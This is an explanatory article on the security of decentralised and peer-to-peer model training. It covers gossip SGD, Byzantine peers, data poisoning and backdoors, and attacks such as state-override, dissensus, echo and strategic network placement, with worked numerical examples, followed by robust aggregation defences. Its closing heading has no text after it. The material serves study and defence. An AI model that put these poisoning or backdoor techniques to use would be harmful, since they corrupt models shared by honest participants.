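# Security of Decentralised and Peer-to-Peer Model Training with Unvetted Participants

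## How models are trained without a central server

In decentralised, or peer-to-peer, training, many participants share the computing needed to train a machine-learning model and pass their results directly to one another. No single machine collects and checks all the results. The participants may be phones, office computers or rented graphics processors (GPUs), and in some projects they are strangers to each other. This creates a security problem, because each participant's results affect everyone else's model, and some participants may want the model to fail, either generally or in a particular way that benefits them.

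A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training usually adjusts them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the computer takes a small random batch of examples and calculates the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that would most increase the model's error. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets how far. Large models need many processors at once, and inside one company's data centre these are strictly coordinated. *Agora* (2026), a paper on pretraining language models over the internet, describes how every copy of the model holds identical parameters, exchanges gradients with the other copies at each step, and applies the same change. Because one owner controls every machine, there is no need to check for deliberately falsified gradients.

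### Federated averaging

The best-known departure from this set-up moved the data out of the data centre but kept a server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train on what people type and photograph on their phones without uploading it. In their method, federated averaging, the server starts each round by picking a random share of the participating devices, which they call clients, and sending them the current model. Each client trains that model for a while on its own data and returns the result. The server then averages:

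w(new) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the model that client k sends back, nₖ is the number of training examples it holds, and n is the total. The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than synchronised SGD, where clients report after every step. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that clients must still trust the server to some extent. They listed clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems they did not address.

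Averaging the parameters of two models often doesn't produce a working model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images. When the two models started from different random parameters, the averaged model performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either original model. Federated averaging provides this common starting point because the server sends every selected client the same model at the start of each round. Without a server, participants need another way to keep their models' parameters close together.

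### Decentralised SGD

The standard method for doing so comes from Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*. Their concern was traffic. A server that talks to n machines handles a number of messages proportional to n in every round, and on a slow network everyone waits for it. In their algorithm the participants, or peers, form a communication graph, and each peer talks only to the few others it has a link to, its neighbours. All peers begin with the same parameters, and each then keeps its own model and repeats three steps:

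1. It draws a batch from its own data and computes the gradient for its current model.
2. It exchanges models with its neighbours.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own model and theirs, and applies its gradient to the result.

A peer may equally well apply the gradient first and send out the already improved model; Lian and colleagues note that their analysis survives the swap. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning*, write the update in that second order:

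xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · [ xⱼ(t) − η · gⱼ(t) ]

Peer i's next model is a weighted sum, over all peers j, of j's model after one gradient step, xⱼ − ηgⱼ, where xⱼ is j's current model, gⱼ is its gradient and η is the learning rate. The mixing weight wᵢⱼ sets how much peer j counts in peer i's average, and it is zero when the two have no link. The weights are symmetric, and the weights each peer uses add up to one. The weights that all peers, including itself, give its model therefore also add up to one, so the averaging step leaves the mean of all the models unchanged. Averaging spreads both planted errors and honest progress among the peers without removing any of either from the mean, so only later gradient steps can undo an error.

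Gossip training, the general name for such schemes, is closely related to federated training. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, point out that if every client takes part in every round and trains on a single batch, federated averaging does the same calculation as decentralised SGD on a graph where every peer is linked to every other. But federated clients receive only the average, while a gossiping peer receives each neighbour's update separately, which matters for both privacy and sabotage.

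Lian and colleagues tested their decentralised method on up to 112 GPUs and found that it needed about as many passes over the data as training with a central server. It finished up to ten times sooner when they limited the bandwidth or added delay, but had no advantage on a fast network. They ran all the machines themselves, and the algorithm averages whatever a neighbour sends.

### Why sparse graphs spread information slowly

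Since each peer has its own model, the models can drift apart. The usual measure of drift is the consensus distance, the average squared difference between each peer's model and the mean model x̄:

Ξ²(t) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖ xᵢ(t) − x̄(t) ‖²

It is zero when all peers hold the same model. (Pasquini and colleagues average over pairs of peers instead, which gives a number roughly twice as large.)

If n peers are all linked to one another and every mixing weight is 1/n, one exchange brings the consensus distance to zero, because every peer computes the same average. In a ring, each peer has two neighbours and gives a weight of one third to each of them and to itself. If one peer has learned something the others lack, counted as one unit, that peer and its two neighbours each hold a third of a unit after one exchange. After two exchanges, five peers hold 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. In a ring of 64,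 the peer on the far side receives nothing until the 32nd exchange, and then only a trace. Pasquini and colleagues work through a similar case on a chain, where an update from the fifth peer has a weight of only 1/54 by the time it reaches the first.

Theorists summarise this with the spectral gap, which is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue (in absolute size) of the table of mixing weights. Each exchange shrinks the peers' distance from their mean by at least this fraction. The gap is 1 for the fully connected graph. For a ring, it falls with the square of the number of peers, according to *Topology-aware Generalization of Decentralized SGD* (2022). With weights of one third, a ring's gap is about 0.05 for 16 peers and 0.003 for 64. In an exponential graph, where each peer links to others at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the gap falls only with the logarithm of the number of peers.

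The slow spread measurably reduces accuracy. Kong and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. With exact averaging among all machines, accuracy was 92.9% on 16 machines and 92.7% on 64. On a ring, it was 92.4% on 16 and 89.6% on 64. They also proved that training converges as fast as it would with exact averaging, even if the peers do not agree perfectly, as long as the consensus distance stays below a critical value. In their experiments, this mattered in the early phase of training, and running several exchanges per round was enough to keep the peers close.

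The spectral gap does not fully predict how fast a network learns, however. *Beyond spectral gap* (Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi, 2022) found that larger rings learned faster, up to a plateau, on a simple test problem where all peers drew on the same data. The older theory predicts that training on an infinitely long ring makes no progress, because its spectral gap is zero. But a peer gains from the models a few links away even if it does not agree with peers on the far side of the ring. This does not contradict the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, since Vogels and colleagues measured the time to reach a target on a toy problem, while Kong and colleagues measured the final accuracy of a real network. In both cases, a peer's final model depends mostly on its own neighbourhood, and the peer has no quick way to find out what the rest of the network holds.

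### What peers send each other

Gossip training assumes that each peer can hold and train the whole model. Researchers have worked out most of the theory on small image classifiers, for which this is easy. It is harder for large language models, so people have turned to other arrangements, which differ in what the peers send each other.

| Arrangement | What a peer holds | What it sends | What the receiver does with it |
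|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | Its own version of the model | Model parameters | Averages them into its own version |
| Data parallelism | A full replica, kept identical to the others | A gradient from its own batch of data | Combines all the gradients and takes the common step |
| Pipeline stages | A few consecutive layers | Activations forwards, their gradients backwards | Feeds them into its own layers |
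| Shared reinforcement learning | A recent copy of the model | Answers that the copy generated | Trains the model on them |

Data parallelism applies the data-centre scheme from the beginning of this section over longer distances. The replicas exchange gradients as large as the model at every step, which is too much data for home connections. Newer algorithms let each replica train alone for many steps before it synchronises. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) estimates that this reduces communication by a factor of up to about 500, enough to make ordinary internet links usable. Each peer then sends the accumulated change in its parameters over those steps.

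Even so, every peer must fit the entire model in memory. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, consider that impractical for models with billions of parameters when the peers are scattered volunteers, so they study pipelines, in which each peer holds only some of the layers. The first peer runs an input through its layers and sends the resulting activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, to the second peer. Each peer does the same in turn until the last one computes the error. Gradients of the error with respect to those activations then travel back along the chain, and each peer uses them to update its layers. In practice, several peers usually hold copies of the same group of layers, called a stage, and process different batches, which adds data parallelism within each stage. Models can also be split in other ways, for instance inside a single layer,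 but the survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) finds that decentralised projects have relied mainly on data parallelism and pipelines.

The last row of the table covers reinforcement learning, a later phase of a language model's training. The model attempts problems, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the well-rated ones more likely. Generating the attempts is easy to distribute because they are short pieces of text that a peer can produce without communicating with other machines. Kryś and colleagues expect this phase to suit scattered machines particularly well. A peer that only generates answers never changes the shared parameters directly, so it can influence the model only through the answers the model learns from.

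### Three meanings of "decentralised"

McMahan and colleagues called federated learning decentralised because the data stay on the phones. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, object that its communication graph is a star with the server in the middle, the textbook picture of a centralised network. They add that the same literature divides federated learning into "centralized" and "decentralized" kinds. The meaning of "distributed" also varies. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, use "distributed" for systems with a coordinating server and "decentralized" for systems without one, but note that other authors treat the two as synonyms or reverse them.

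For security, it helps to distinguish three properties: there is no server, the machines are in many places, and nobody vets the participants. A system can have one of these without another. Some of the runs by Lian and colleagues had no server but used GPUs inside a single computer. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, which Kryś and colleagues cite as an example of one company coordinating training in many locations. A federated system that accepts updates from any phone with the right app installed does practically no vetting, although a server runs it.

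Kryś and colleagues would reserve the term "decentralised" for training that runs on computing power provided by a community, with no central coordinator. This definition combines the first property with something close to the third. They also split the first property in two. A project may synchronise its models without a server and still depend on an organisation to assign the work and monitor the machines. Writing in July 2025, they knew of no training protocol that had become fully decentralised.

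Each of these properties removes a different protection. Without a server, no machine can compare all the updates. Machines in many places tend to differ in speed and hardware, so honest results look less alike. When participants are unvetted, nobody knows how many of them are the same person.

### Byzantine peers, poisoning and backdoors

A Byzantine peer is one that may send anything and may coordinate with other Byzantine peers. The name comes from a 1982 puzzle in which generals surrounding a city must agree by messenger on whether to attack, while some of them are traitors. As Yang and colleagues recount, no procedure can protect the loyal generals unless they make up more than two thirds of the total, so a group of three cannot tolerate even one traitor.

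A peer can meet this definition without malice. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *Agora*, mostly because of faulty GPUs or memory. A machine that stops has a crash fault, which is the milder case. A machine with bad memory that kept running and sent out wrong gradients would count as a Byzantine peer.

In a poisoning attack, a peer deliberately sends corrupted data, updates or results to change the trained model. Plain averaging does not protect against this. Suppose ten peers average their gradients for one parameter, and the nine honest ones each send 1. The tenth can make the average −1 by sending −19, since (9 − 19) / 10 = −1. Yang and colleagues give the general form of this calculation, which shows that a single Byzantine participant can steer the model wherever it likes. They add that the false value has to grow with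 the number of participants, so such a crude attack is likely to stand out.

A backdoor is harder to notice because it makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, a road-sign classifier might read every sign correctly except stop signs with a small yellow square on them, which it classifies as speed limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs stays the same, so a peer that tests a neighbour's model on its own data will find nothing wrong.

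## What a malicious peer can do that a malicious client of a server cannot

In federated training, a malicious client can send the server only one update per round. The server averages it with the other clients' updates and returns only the result, so the client never sees what the others sent and cannot choose whom its own update reaches. It can still do harm, because a large enough false value can shift a plain average by any amount. Gossip training loosens all three restrictions, and each change helps the attacker.

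### More weight on fewer victims

If peers reject any update above a certain size, an attacker cannot send enormous values, and its influence depends on how many models the victim averages. Pasquini and colleagues point out that, with equal weights, one participant determines at most 1/m of the victim's next model, where m is the number of models averaged, including the victim's own. With a server, m equals n, the total number of participants, whereas in a gossip network it is only the size of the victim's neighbourhood.

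One of the tested networks was a torus of 36 peers, a grid whose edges wrap around so that every peer has four neighbours. Each peer averages its own model with its neighbours' models, so m is 5 and a malicious neighbour controls a fifth of the victim's average. A malicious client among 36 clients of a server would control only 1/36. The gap widens as the torus grows, because m stays at 5 while n increases. If a victim has only one neighbour, that neighbour controls half of the victim's average.

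This weight applies only to the attacker's immediate neighbours. In a ring of 64 peers with mixing weights of one third, an attacker that shifts its update by one unit moves each of its two neighbours by a third of a unit in that round, and nobody else. With a server, the same shift would move all 64 models by 1/64 of a unit. The total movement across the other participants is therefore smaller in the ring, at two thirds of a unit against almost a full unit with a server, but it is concentrated on two victims. In later rounds the error spreads, while honest training works against it. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) reports that a backdoor planted through one peer in a ring survived for only a few links from its source. Sparse gossip therefore suits an attacker targeting a particular victim better than one who wants to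 corrupt everybody quickly.

Several attackers can also connect to the same victim. Three attackers in a network of 1,000 peers make up only 0.3% of it, but if the victim has four neighbours and three are these attackers, they send most of the messages it receives. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) stresses this point because many defences assume that attackers stay below some share, such as a third. That assumption may be false for the victim even when it is true of the whole network.

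### Different messages to different neighbours

A peer equivocates when it sends conflicting updates to different neighbours in the same round. A federated client cannot do this because it sends updates only to the server. A gossiping peer sends an update to each neighbour separately, and those neighbours have no routine way to discover that their copies differ, because each receives updates only from its own neighbours.

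Digital signatures prove who sent a message, but they do not prevent equivocation, in which a peer sends contradictory messages to different recipients. *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (2026), which proposes a protocol for training without a server, assumes that message authentication is the only limit on what Byzantine peers send. Recipients could expose an equivocating peer by comparing the messages it signed, but ordinary gossip training does not include this step.

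An attacker can use equivocation to keep honest peers apart. Suppose one honest peer holds 4 and its honest neighbour holds 10. Without an attacker, both would move to their average, 7. An attacker linked to both sends −2 to the first peer, whose average is then (4 + 10 − 2) / 3 = 4, and 16 to the second, whose average is (4 + 10 + 16) / 3 = 10, so neither moves. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) introduced this as the "dissensus" attack. The attacker sends each victim roughly the mirror image of its honest neighbours' average, so the consensus distance shrinks more slowly or even grows. The attack has no effect on a server that averages all the contributions, because the false ones cancel out. In the example, the mean of 4, 10, −2 and 16 is 7, the correct value. The attack can damage training considerably, because peers whose models drift too far apart early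 on end up with less accurate ones, as the experiments on consensus distance in the previous section showed.

### Waiting for the others' messages

A "rushing" peer holds back its own message until it has read everyone else's. In gossip training, neighbours send their models directly to the attacker, which can use them to calculate its reply. A client in federated training would gain nothing by waiting, because the other clients send their updates to the server and the waiting client sees only the average after the round ends.

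Pasquini and colleagues built the state-override attack on this possibility. Take a single parameter and a victim with two neighbours, one honest and one malicious. After its own training step the victim holds 1, and the honest neighbour sends 3. The attacker wants the victim to end the round at 10. Since the victim averages three numbers, they have to add up to 30, so the attacker sends 30 − 1 − 3 = 26. The victim computes (1 + 3 + 26) / 3 = 10. In general:

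attacker's message = m · target − (sum of the other models in the victim's average)

The attacker does this for every parameter at once and so replaces the victim's whole model with one it chose. Whatever the victim and its honest neighbours learned in that round is lost. The replacement may contain a backdoor, consist of random numbers that make the model useless, or be designed to make the victim's next update reveal its training data (see "What peers can learn about each other's data").

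The malicious peer has to exaggerate its false message, but by less than a client of a server would. In the example, the honest average is 2, the target is 8 above it, and the message is 24 above it. The message is therefore three times as far from the average as the target is, and in general this factor is m. A client trying the same thing on a server with 1,000 participants would need a factor of 1,000, and it wouldn't know the sum to subtract.

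The attack works only under certain conditions:

- The attacker must receive the updates of the victim and of all the victim's neighbours. In a ring of four or more peers no one is in this position, because the victim's two neighbours have no link to each other.
- The attacker must know who those neighbours are. It can often work this out by checking which combination of last round's messages best explains the victim's current model.
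- The victim must use plain averaging. A rule that caps how far one neighbour can pull the average would shrink a message like 26 (see "Averaging rules that tolerate malicious neighbours"). Pasquini and colleagues maintain that such rules hamper the attack without preventing it entirely, but the experiment they offer as proof used a different attack, which the next subsection describes.
- The attacker must send last.

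A system can remove the last advantage by making everyone send at the same moment, but this is a weak protection because the attacker can use the previous round's messages instead. Suppose the victim and its honest neighbour held 0.8 and 3.1 a round ago. The attacker sends 30 − 3.9 = 26.1, and the victim ends up at 10.03 instead of 10. The error is small because models change little from one round to the next. In a test where the victim had one honest neighbour, the attacker still determined at least 98.7% of the victim's model, and the figure approached 100% towards the end of training.

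An attacker with enough links can override many victims in the same round by sending each one a message computed for that victim. In federated training, only the server has comparable power, because it sends every client the model that the client starts from.

### Sending a victim its own update

In the echo attack, the attacker sends the victim's update back to it, or sends back an estimate of what the victim's own data contributed, which it obtains by subtracting the other neighbours' average. The victim averages this in as if it were new information from a neighbour, so its own data count more than once in its model and other participants' data count less. Over successive rounds, the model fits the victim's examples more closely and performs worse on new ones. The attack needs neither large numbers nor precise timing. The attacker can also send the echo to its other neighbours, who pass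 a diluted version on to the victim if they have links to it.

Pasquini and colleagues measured the effect by generalisation error, the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data, and report a fourfold rise. In an appendix, they compare the victim with untargeted peers in the torus of 36 peers and find an average difference of about tenfold. The attacker needed no training data and little computing power, because it only processed what others had sent. Victims with few neighbours were affected most, as expected from the 1/m argument.

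A federated client cannot carry out the echo attack because it never receives another client's update, and sending the shared model back to the server has almost no effect. The attack mainly aims to make the victim memorise its own data, which an eavesdropper can then extract more easily. Any filter that compares a neighbour's model with the victim's own will also treat the echoed update as harmless, because the two are so similar.

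### Choosing a position in the network

With a server, all clients are equally far from one another, so it makes no difference which of them an attacker controls. In a sparse communication graph, the attacker's position matters a great deal, because the number of its links determines how many victims it reaches directly, and the number of each victim's links determines how much weight the attacker's message has there. Many gossip systems let participants pick their neighbours. Supporters count this as an advantage because peers can link to others with similar data or hardware, but it also lets an attacker look for the position that gives it the most influence.

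*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) tests how much an attacker's position in the network matters. The researchers simulated 60 peers learning to recognise handwritten digits, and the attacker controlled three of them, or 5%. Each malicious peer put a trigger on half of its training images, labelled those images as the digit 2, and multiplied the resulting update by ten. The researchers tested random graphs, where peers are linked by chance; small-world graphs, which combine close-knit neighbourhoods with a few long-distance links; and scale-free graphs, where some hubs have very many links. They placed the attackers either at random or by a measure of importance, such as the number of links or PageRank. Google developed PageRank to rank web pages, and it gives higher scores to nodes with links from other important nodes.

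In the small-world graph with PageRank placement, the finished models classified 97% of ordinary images correctly, so users would not have noticed the attack. The models assigned 99% of images with the trigger to the attacker's class. An attacker who could see only 20% of the network, and had to choose positions within it, still reached 98%.

Placement mainly affected how soon the attack worked. While the models' accuracy was between 90% and 93%, attackers at well-connected points were about twice as successful as randomly placed ones. By the time accuracy reached 97%, the backdoor worked wherever the attackers were placed. Early in training, the attack also worked better when some messages between peers failed to arrive, which fits the 1/m argument because each remaining message then carries more weight. On CIFAR-10, with 30 peers, a single malicious peer succeeded even though it altered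 only 0.5% of its images and did not enlarge its updates.

Syros and colleagues call the scale-free graph the most vulnerable and blame its hubs. The comparison is not quite fair, because their scale-free graph had 576 links and their random graph 166. Gabrielli and Tolomei avoided this problem by giving six kinds of graph similar numbers of links, between four and five per peer on average. They also replaced general measures of importance with one that follows the gossip itself. It asks how much averaging weight flows from the attackers to the honest peers over the whole of training:

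Φ = (1 / h) · Σₜ Σᵢ Σₖ (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ

W is the table of mixing weights, and (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ, an entry of its t-th power, is the weight that peer k's model has in peer i's after t exchanges. The sums run over all rounds t, all honest peers i and all attackers k, and h is the number of honest peers. The score is higher when attackers influence honest peers rather than each other. In a ring with weights of one third, two adjacent attackers reach only two honest peers in the first exchange, with a total weight of 2/3, while two attackers far apart reach four, with a total weight of 4/3.

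The experiment used 50 peers, five of them malicious, and 30 rounds of training on handwritten digits. The malicious peers put a trigger on a fifth of their images and otherwise trained normally. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that honest peers' models assigned to the attacker's class after training, averaged over five runs.

| Communication graph | Attackers placed at random | Attackers with the most links | Attackers placed by the score Φ |
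|---|---|---|---|
| Tight groups, each joined to several others | 41.4 | 39.1 | 45.3 |
| Tight groups joined in a ring | 38.6 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Links between nearby peers only | 32.3 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Loose communities with some hubs | 27.2 | 56.0 | 64.7 |
| Scale-free | 19.7 | 49.6 | 59.5 |
| Dense core with a sparse periphery | 17.0 | 50.4 | 60.6 |

Choosing which positions to take in the network can roughly triple the attack's success if a few peers hold the network together, but gains the attacker little if all positions are much alike. Taking over the most-connected peers works in the first kind of network but not in the second, so a defender cannot rely on watching those peers alone. The averages come from only five runs, and some are uncertain by ten percentage points or more, but the largest differences are well beyond that.

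Randomly placed attackers did much worse here than in the experiments by Syros and colleagues, where even they eventually succeeded, probably because they enlarged their updates tenfold and training lasted up to 200 rounds. Position seems to matter most when an attacker has little time or wants to avoid notice.

The attackers' position in the network also affects how far one can trust published tests of defences. BALANCE is a robust aggregation rule for gossip training in which each peer ignores neighbours whose models are too far from its own. Its original evaluation included networks of 20 peers with four attackers in fixed places. Gabrielli and Tolomei rebuilt two of these networks and measured backdoor success rates of 39.2% on the random graph and 16.0% on the ring. When they moved the four attackers to places chosen by their score and changed nothing else, the rates rose to 99.8% and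 82.4%, so the original placement had made the rule look far stronger than it was.

These attackers knew the whole communication graph, which stayed fixed, and could take over any peer before training began. A stranger who joins an open network usually cannot take over a particular participant, but may be able to choose which peers to link to. The result with a 20% view suggests that knowing part of the graph is often enough. An attacker can also join under several names to occupy several places in the graph (see "Fake identities, coalitions and agreement among strangers").

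Defences borrowed from federated learning did poorly when Syros and colleagues let each peer apply them to its neighbours' updates. With 10% attackers in the small-world graph, discarding the highest and lowest value of every parameter left the attack's success rate at 100% and slowed training. Clipping, which scales down any update above a size limit, cut the success rate to 40% at the strictest of the three limits they report, but greatly reduced accuracy. With looser limits, the attack succeeded almost as often as with no defence. Clipping with two limits, a strict one for neighbours' updates and one ten times looser for the peer's own, stopped the attack completely, and accuracy still reached 96%. They tested this only against attackers who did not adapt to the defence, and left adaptive attackers to future work.

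### Nobody sees all the updates

A server receives every update in a round, so it can look for outliers, compare clients over time and exclude the suspicious ones. In the bachelor's thesis *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models* (Delft University of Technology, 2025), Donev notes that the classical robust rules assume access to all the updates, which no gossiping peer has. A peer with four neighbours can only compare each neighbour's update with the other three and its own. If three of the neighbours are attackers, the honest neighbour's update can look like the outlier.

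The harm can therefore be uneven and hard to notice from outside. Li and colleagues trained ten peers on small pictures of clothing under the BALANCE rule. Without attackers, the peers' final accuracies ranged from 81% to 89%. When some peers trained on deliberately mislabelled pictures, the average fell by only four points, to 82%, but the worst-off peer dropped to 75% while the best still reached 87%. In federated training, every participant receives the same model, so a decline affects them all and any of them can detect it.

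Li and colleagues propose giving every peer the full collection of updates. In each round the peers tell one another which updates they have received, and they count an update only if enough of them got the same version. Everyone then averages the same set, and equivocation fails because not enough peers received any single version of the attacker's update. In their tests with ten peers, accuracy under equivocation came close to that of ordinary federated training. The method requires that fewer than a third of the peers are Byzantine, the same limit as in the Byzantine generals problem. It also requires every peer to communicate with every other, which loses the reduction in traffic that motivated sparse gossip. Agreeing on models of moderate size took from seconds to tens of seconds per round, and the largest network they tried had 13 peers.

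### What removing the server does protect against

Supporters of decentralised training reasonably argue that a server is itself a danger, since everything depends on one machine and whoever runs it. If the server breaks down, training stops for everybody. Some groups, such as the robot swarms with unreliable radio links that Li and colleagues consider, may have no machine that could serve as a stable leader. A dishonest server is also the most powerful attacker possible in federated training, because it can set every client's model within one round and read every update that clients don't encrypt.

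Gossip training removes these threats because no single failure stops the whole network and no operator has power over all participants merely because of its role. However, if peers wait for all their neighbours before continuing, a malicious peer can delay its neighbours by sending nothing.

Without a server, someone else may also gain its power over the models. Pasquini and colleagues argue that federated learning has at most one such powerful attacker, whereas in gossip training any participant with enough links can become one. This is fully true only if peers can link to whomever they like. On a fixed, sparse graph, an attacker can bias its neighbours but can seldom override them. But someone has to design that graph and make strangers keep to it, which Pasquini and colleagues observe is hard without a central organiser. A dishonest organiser could give itself a link to every peer and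 would then be as dangerous as a dishonest server.

Participants who know each other benefit from the freedom to choose neighbours, because they can refuse links from anyone they do not trust. A group of hospitals could train a diagnostic model this way. But Syros and colleagues warn that a data breach at one hospital could spread poisoned updates to all the others, so each hospital would have to trust its partners' computer security as well as their good intentions.

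## Averaging rules that tolerate malicious neighbours

Participants who cannot vet one another can still use a robust aggregation rule, which combines a peer's model with its neighbours' models so that a minority of bad ones can shift the result only by a limited amount. On a communication graph, such a rule has to bring the honest peers' models close to each other and to a good model. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who introduced BALANCE in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, point out that closeness alone is weak evidence that a rule works, because all honest peers may have settled on the same bad model. They judge each rule by the honest peer with the highest error, because a low average error can hide a few ruined models.

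Theorists often study the averaging separately from the learning. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, set a minimal test for it. The averaging must bring the honest peers closer, on average, to the mean of the models they started with:

(1/h) · Σᵢ ‖ xᵢ⁺ − x̄ ‖² ≤ r · (1/h) · Σᵢ ‖ xᵢ − x̄ ‖², with r < 1

Here h is the number of honest peers, xᵢ and xᵢ⁺ are honest peer i's model before and after averaging, and x̄ is the mean of the honest peers' models before averaging. Peers that ignore all their neighbours leave the error unchanged, which corresponds to r = 1. A rule that fails the test may therefore do no better than not communicating.

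### Why a server's rules do not carry over

Many robust averaging rules exist for federated learning. They can treat an update far from the rest as suspicious because every client starts the round with the same model. A peer in gossip training has fewer models to compare, and these differ even when every peer is honest.

Suppose two groups of honest peers have only a few links between them. Everyone in one group holds 0 and everyone in the other holds 10. A peer at the border receives three 0s from its own group and one 10 from the other. If its rule discards the most extreme value, it drops the 10, and its counterpart in the other group drops the 0. The groups never converge, even without an attacker.

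Many server rules also require the number of updates to distrust as an input. A server needs only one such number for the whole system, but in a gossip network the number varies from peer to peer, and no peer knows its own (see "Fake identities, coalitions and agreement among strangers" for how attackers can outnumber a victim's honest neighbours). *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a study of mislabelled training data in gossip networks, notes that the robust rules it analyses can exist only if fewer than half of a peer's inputs are poisoned.

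Other server rules rely on a trusted reference. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small dataset it holds and gives no weight to updates that point away from its own. Fang and colleagues adapted this to gossip by letting each peer use its own model as the reference. But FLTrust assumes that the reference data resemble everyone's data combined, and one peer's data rarely do. Under one attack that Fang and colleagues tested on digit recognition, the worst-off honest peer misclassified 88% of the test images, compared with 90% for random guessing.

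Robust averaging can also introduce bias. Plain gossip with symmetric weights preserves the mean of the models, but this no longer holds if each peer replaces its model with a robust average of the models around it. Gaucher and colleagues show that on a sparse graph the peers then get a biased estimate of the mean, unless further assumptions hold, such as all peers having the same kind of data. They recommend applying the robust rule to the differences between a peer's model and its neighbours' models.

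### Trimming and filtering

If a peer holds 1.0 for some parameter and receives 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100, the plain mean of all five values is 20.8.

Trimming removes the extremes. For each parameter separately, the peer discards the b highest and the b lowest values it received, where b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours it expects, and averages the rest with its own:

xᵢ⁺ = (xᵢ + sum of the remaining values) / (nᵢ − 2b + 1)

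nᵢ is the number of neighbours. With b = 1, the peer drops 100 and 0.9 and gets (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.0) / 3 = 1.03. Two early gossip methods work this way. ByRDiE goes through the parameters one at a time, while BRIDGE processes the whole model in one exchange. Every peer needs more than 2b neighbours, and the honest peers must be able to reach each other by many routes, because trimming can cut up to b honest links at each peer on top of the Byzantine ones. BRIDGE's guarantee for sparse graphs also assumes that the peers' data come from the same source.

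UBAR, also known as Mozi, filters whole models in two stages. The peer first keeps the neighbours whose models are closest to its own, leaving out as many as it believes to be malicious. It then tests the remaining models on its own data and averages those with a lower error than its own model. The second stage can catch a model that is close but harmful. However, it requires extra computation, since the peer has to run every remaining model, and it cannot detect a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact. Fang and colleagues also note that UBAR has no proof that every honest peer will end up with an accurate model.

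### Clipping, and the attacker who stays within the limit

Clipping keeps every message but limits its pull. In ClippedGossip, by He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, who also devised the dissensus attack, a peer shortens each difference from its own model to a maximum length τ before adding it:

xᵢ⁺ = xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τ)

A difference shorter than τ stays unchanged, and a longer one keeps its direction but is shortened to length τ. In the example, the differences are 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 99. If τ is 0.2 and every weight is one fifth, the last difference is shortened to 0.2 and the peer moves to 1.0 + 0.2/5 = 1.04.

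The attacker can get the same result without sending 100, by sending a much less suspicious value, 0.2 above the victim's model, in every round. If the victim's honest neighbours stay near 1.0, they pull the victim back and it settles at about 1.07. But if the attacker has links to all the honest peers, they rise together by 0.04 per round, with none pulling the others back, and reach 2.0 after 25 rounds. The first version of *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher et al., 2024) explains that, in general, a constant limit lets in a constant error at every step, so the drift continues for as long as the peers keep averaging.

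Training counteracts this drift, because the honest peers' gradients point towards better parameters. If each gradient step moves a peer a tenth of the way back to the best value, 1.0, the drift stops at 1.4, where a step back of 0.04 cancels the attacker's push. If the learning rate is ten times lower, as it often is late in training, the drift stops at 5.0. A fixed limit therefore protects least when the honest peers are taking their smallest steps.

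The obvious remedy is to let the limit shrink as the honest peers come to agree. The theory behind ClippedGossip does this with the threshold

τᵢ = √( (1/βᵢ) · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ‖ xᵢ − xⱼ ‖² ), summed over honest neighbours j only

where βᵢ is the total weight of peer i's Byzantine neighbours. (The full formula uses the expected value of the squared distance.) In the example this gives 0.14. Unfortunately, the peer must already know which neighbours are honest. If it includes the attacker's 100 in the sum by mistake, the threshold rises to 99, so that nothing is clipped and the peer ends up at 20.8 again. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi also offer a workable substitute, but Gaucher and colleagues note that their theory does not cover it.

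Nearest-neighbour averaging (NNA) needs no such knowledge beyond the number b. The peer drops the b models farthest from its own and averages the rest with its own model. In the example it drops 100 and stays at 1.0, the best result of any rule so far. But an attacker can get an honest model dropped by sending a value slightly closer to the peer's own. Suppose the honest neighbours hold 1.0, 1.05 and 0.9, and the attacker sends 1.09. The peer drops the honest 0.9, keeps the attacker's value and moves to 1.035, whereas the honest average is 0.988. For this reason, Gaucher and colleagues consider dropping large differences "too brutal" and prefer to shorten them.

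### How many malicious neighbours any rule can withstand

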